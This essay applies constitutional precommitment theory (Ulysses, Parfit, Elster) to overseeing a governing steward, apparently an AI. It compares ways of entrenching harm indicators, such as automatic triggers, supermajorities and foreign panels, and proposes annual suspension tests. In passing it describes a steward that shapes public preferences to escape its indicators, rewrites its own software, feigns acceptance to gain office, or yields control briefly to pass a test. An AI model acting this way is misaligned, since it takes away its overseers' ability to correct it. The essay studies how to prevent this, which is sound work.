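A reader's comment below *Culture As A Cruel Master* asks why people should oppose cultural drift at all. Our present values also came from culture, so it is unclear why we should think them better than later ones. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks students a similar question about the *Odyssey*. Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. Pelc asks how the crew know which Ulysses to trust.

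Ulysses is a fairly easy case, because the song affects him only briefly. Parfit described a harder one. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals expects to inherit a large estate. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants and can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. In middle age he changes his mind and asks her to consent. He is sober and well informed, and unlike Ulysses, he will not soon return to his old view. It is not obvious that she should side with his younger self.

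Consent is another difficulty. *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, a set of notes on an essay by Stephen Holmes, points out that a constitution also binds later generations, who never agreed to it. The people who wrote it may have been wrong, too. A European government drawing up a list of indicators in 1800 might well have included church attendance and left out girls' schooling.

However, earlier values can serve as a check on a steward even if they are no wiser than the later ones, as long as they are independent of the steward. Someone who suspects that her financial adviser has talked her into a bad investment may consult a friend who has never met him, even if the friend knows less about money. This independence is a good reason to use an old list to start an inquiry, but a much weaker reason to use it to decide policy, since people can also change their values because they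 have learned something, perhaps from the steward itself.

### What constitutions can bind

Many writers have compared constitutions to Ulysses's ropes. Elster once did too, but in *Ulises revisitado* he says he took the idea more seriously than it deserved. He quotes the historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that people in politics never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster considers this extreme but probably closer to the truth than the view that constitutions are essentially acts of self-binding. A majority that expects to lose power, for instance, may write its opinions into the constitution to restrain its successors. Elster adds that an individual can have someone else bind them, but only international bodies with real powers can hold a society to its promise from outside.

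Elster is mostly concerned with temporary passions and with plans that people will later be tempted to abandon. He explicitly leaves out lasting changes in what people want because he sees no counterpart to them in constitutional self-binding. A steward that shaped preferences would create that counterpart, so devices designed for a society in a temporary rage may not work against such a steward.

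Some constitutions put certain clauses beyond amendment. Article 79(3) of Germany's constitution protects the country's federal structure and certain basic principles, including human dignity, and the Federal Constitutional Court can strike down an amendment that conflicts with fundamental principles. But Elster notes that Article 79 does not list itself among the protected clauses, which leaves open whether parliament could repeal the protection first and then change what it protected. Overseers who wanted to entrench a list of indicators should therefore also entrench the rule for changing it.

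An ordinary law would not be enough. Poland once had a law requiring a two-thirds majority for parliament to overrule the constitutional court, but parliament could change that law by a simple majority. Elster calls the requirement essentially fictitious.

### Four arrangements for the list

A society could fix its triggers in advance so that they act without a vote. If infant deaths rose by a fifth over three years, for example, investigators from abroad would start work and the steward's authority over the health budget would lapse. This would happen even if the steward had shaped people's preferences so that the deaths no longer shocked them. But a mistake in a fixed list lasts. If the list counted every fall in the birth rate as a harm, the trigger would keep going off as women gained schooling and contraception, and people might then abandon the whole scheme. Tocqueville, who helped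 draft France's constitution of 1848, thought it less dangerous to make orderly change easy than to try to make a form of government last for ever.

Alternatively, later majorities could revise the list whenever they liked. They could correct the mistake about birth rates at the next election and add a harm that nobody had thought of before the steward took office. But the steward could remove an indicator by changing what the majority wanted. Even without a steward, governments sometimes respond to an unwelcome ruling by changing the rules. According to Elster, when India's supreme court struck down laws as unconstitutional, parliament regularly responded by amending the constitution.

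A compromise would allow revision only after a delay or with a larger majority. In Sweden, two successive parliaments have to pass a constitutional amendment. Suppose 40% of voters want to stop counting infant deaths, and the steward's influence raises that share by three percentage points a year. A simple majority would drop the indicator in the fourth year, and a two-thirds majority in the ninth. Requiring two parliaments would add roughly one more term. These rules give people time to notice what is happening, but shaped preferences, unlike anger, may not fade during the wait, and the steward can keep shaping them.

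Letting people outside the steward's influence revise the list would be a better defence against lasting changes. Elster describes a similar solution in monetary policy. A simple rule for the money supply cannot adapt to events, and a rule that covered every event would be impossibly complex, so many countries leave decisions to an independent central bank. A foreign panel could likewise decide whether a proposed change to the list reflected new knowledge or the steward's influence. The panel might judge badly, since it would know less about local life and would not have to live with the results. It might also pursue its own country's interests. No such panel would exist if one steward governed everyone, as could happen if an AI ran a world government like the one described in Hanson's *Futarchy Futurism*.

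| Arrangement | What it protects | Cost if the old list was wrong | Power needed over the steward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers that act without a vote | The response, even if nobody minds the reading | High, because the error keeps causing inquiries or missing harms | A great deal, arranged in advance |
| A list that majorities may revise | People's ability to correct the list | Low, if they can recognise the error | Enough to make an inquiry effective, and people must want to use it |
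| Revision after a delay | The list, until preferences have shifted far enough | Moderate, since the error lasts through the delay | The same as for a revisable list |
| Revision by outsiders | The list, even after a lasting change in preferences | Moderate, and higher if the outsiders are ignorant or biased | Enough for outsiders to get in and enforce their decisions |

Overseers could combine these by keeping the few triggers for death and hunger fixed and letting majorities revise the rest of the list. Hanson's rule about old definitions suggests a further safeguard. A majority could stop an indicator from triggering inquiries but could not stop statisticians from publishing it. Later readers, or foreigners, could then still see what had happened to infant deaths after people lost interest in them. Similarly, Norway's government may give the central bank instructions but has to inform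 parliament, so it cannot interfere secretly.

### Power over a steward in office

Every arrangement in the table needs someone who can restrain the steward. Ulysses's crew used ropes, and *Parchment and Politics* asks what equivalent makes powerful people in a political community obey constitutional rules that go against their immediate interests. A human president depends on soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who can refuse to cooperate. A steward that ran the police, the banks and the electricity supply might depend on far fewer people, and those people might be the ones whose preferences it had shaped most thoroughly.

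A steward might also accept the list only in order to be appointed. In *Prioritizing Concrete Proposals*, Hanson doubts that authoritarian governments would pursue a sacred goal they had paid lip service to while gaining control. Writing the triggers into the steward's own software would not help much if the steward could rewrite it.

A society could at least arrange for the steward to lose office if nobody acted. For example, the steward's access to public money could expire every year unless a body abroad confirmed that deaths were below the agreed limits. People who had stopped caring about early deaths would then have to act to keep the steward in office, whereas under most arrangements they would have to act to remove it. This works only while the steward needs the money and cannot get it elsewhere.

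Overseers could test their power before they needed it by suspending the steward in one region for a week each year and having people run the hospitals and pay wages. If the region could not manage, or the steward found a reason to postpone the test, the overseers would learn that an alarm could no longer lead to a correction. A successful test would be weaker evidence, because a steward could give up control for a week knowing it would regain control afterward.
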